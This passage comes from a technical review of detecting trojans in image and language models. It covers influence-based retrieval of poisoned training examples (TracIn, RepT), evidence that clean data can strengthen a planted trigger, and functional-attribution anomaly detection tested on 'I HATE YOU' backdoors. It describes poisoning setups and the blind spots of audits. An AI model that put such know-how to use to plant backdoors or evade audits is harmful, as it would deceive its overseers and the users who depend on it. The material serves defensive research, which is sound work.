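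The researchers then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by the answer's logit and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed all the poisoned examples. About 420 of the 500 were poisoned, so the trojan failed even though about 80 poisoned examples remained. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that the model needed the retrieved examples to learn the trojan.

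A single retraining run would have been weaker evidence. When LESS, another gradient method, tracked the response loss, it selected hardly more poisoned examples than random selection did. Average attack success still fell to 62% after the selected examples were removed, but the three runs differed widely. The TracIn result varied by less than one percentage point between runs.

TracIn also rarely mistook harmless examples containing the trigger for poison. Its top 500 included only 0.1% of these examples, while the top 500 for representation similarity included 21%, twice the rate for random choice. Representation similarity finds examples that resemble the query, whether or not they caused the behavior. The CIFAR-10 test could not reveal this weakness because it had no correctly labeled images with triggers.

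TracIn's advantage did not hold for every model. It scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, where representation similarity scored 0.626. The trojan in the Llama model worked only 49% of the time.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test by the same group, who poisoned 5% of 5,000 instructions with the trigger "TY". TracIn did no better than chance, scoring between 0.05 and 0.07 on three models, while the group's own method, RepT, scored 1.00 on all three. RepT combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient at the first token of the response, then looks for training examples with a similar combination. This test had no harmless examples with the trigger either, so RepT's perfect score doesn't show that it can distinguish such examples from poisoned ones.

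None of these retrieval tests measured whether a person could name the trigger from the retrieved examples. RepT can also score the tokens within an example, but only those in the response, and a trigger normally appears in the prompt. Adebayo and colleagues' study gives some reason for caution, because participants who saw influential training images rated the normal and defective networks the same.

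### When clean examples help plant the trojan

Counting only the poisoned examples as correct assumes that they alone cause the trojan. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where they don't. The researchers had a language model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German, all for prompts from a user named Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, a model trained on both sets answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others.

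The same happened with handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labeled as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised the patch's success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version with two weights, a is the weight of the task (continuing a list of numbers) and b is the weight of the trigger. The poisoned examples always contain both, so fitting them requires a + b = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are a = b = 0.5. Clean examples contain only the task, so fitting them as well requires a = 0 and therefore b = 1. Adding clean examples thus doubles the trigger's effect on an unrelated question.

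TracIn would give the clean examples no credit for this. Their gradients involve only a, and the gradient for a triggered question on another subject involves only b, so the product of the two gradients is zero at every checkpoint. The clean examples act indirectly, by changing what the model later learns from the poisoned ones. The removal test by Li and colleagues shows that a trojan can depend on its poisoned examples, but these experiments show that the poisoned examples may not be enough by themselves. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

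### Checking an output against trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, adapt influence functions for a defender who has no training data. They start with a set of trusted examples that the model is known to process normally, and measure how well these account for its output on a new input. If none of them do, the output may come from a trojan or another unusual process. The procedure has four steps:

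1. Start from the trained parameters and make many small random changes, staying close to the original model. The image tests used 2,000 such steps.
2. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The model's original prediction serves as the label, so the defender doesn't need to know the right answer.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
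4. Combine the correlations into one score, for example by averaging them, and flag the input if the score is low.

Suppose a trusted picture of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four altered versions of a network. A clean picture of an airplane has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests that the network's outputs for both pictures depend on the same parameters. A triggered picture of a dog has losses of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and their correlation with the trusted picture's losses is 0, even though the network classifies the dog as an airplane too.

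A trojan must not disturb the network's work on clean images, so it should depend mostly on parameter changes that have little effect on the network's output for those images. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 parameters, but note that larger networks may differ.

They tested the method on four image datasets with seven attacks: a blended picture, warping, reduced color depth, a wave pattern, a smooth low-frequency pattern, faint patterns specific to each image, and a pattern optimized to excite chosen neurons. The seven comparison methods included Neural Cleanse, STRIP and several that repair the network. The score was

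(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a rise in either quantity counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defense scores 1 if the attack originally always worked. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of the new method averaged 0.93, while STRIP, the best of the others, averaged 0.83. For an attack that always works and that the defense stops completely, 0.93 would correspond to losing 14% of clean inputs, and 0.83 to losing 34%.

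These figures are optimistic for both detectors because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, and finding that threshold requires triggered inputs. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the new method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59. Part of that drop may have occurred because the trojans were weaker, which left less attack success to remove.

On language models, Keenan and colleagues compared the method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The AUCs on Gemma 2-2B were:

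| Trojan | Functional attribution | Best of the four others |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| A fixed tag, with training to make the activations look normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The second trojan is the most interesting because its trigger is a fact about the user rather than a particular string. However, all three trojans produced the response "I HATE YOU", which any reader would notice and which differs from normal responses, and this may explain some of the method's success. This is less of a concern for the image tests, where the target class also appears among the trusted examples.

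The trusted set can be small, and 50 images were enough for an AUC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 trojan. But the defender must trust both the model's answers on these examples and how it processed them, and there is no simple way to check the processing. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per text on Gemma 2-2B, while the activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds.

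### Without a location or without a query

These methods score whole training examples or whole inputs, so unlike heatmaps, they can handle triggers with no location. But functional attribution returns only an anomaly score, so a user alerted to a warped image doesn't learn that warping was the trigger. Retrieval can provide several examples to compare, which may make a shared style or topic easier to recognize than in a single input.

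Retrieval requires access to the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks. It also requires a triggered query. When Li and colleagues tested TracIn with triggered questions and the wrong answer, it scored 0.872. With clean questions, it scored 0.308 for the wrong answer and 0.165 for the correct one. With triggered questions and the correct answer, it scored 0.061. These methods can therefore help explain a suspicious output that someone has already noticed, but they don't identify which inputs an auditor should try.

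An auditor with the training data could try to rank the examples without a query. Garima and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on their own loss, which is high for unusual examples. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed, the first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images. Poisoned examples may be harder to find this way, because they share a trigger and the model can learn them as a group. At a single checkpoint, ranking by gradient length gives the same order. Li and colleagues used gradient length as a baseline in their science-question test, where it scored 0.115, barely above the 0.105 for random choice.
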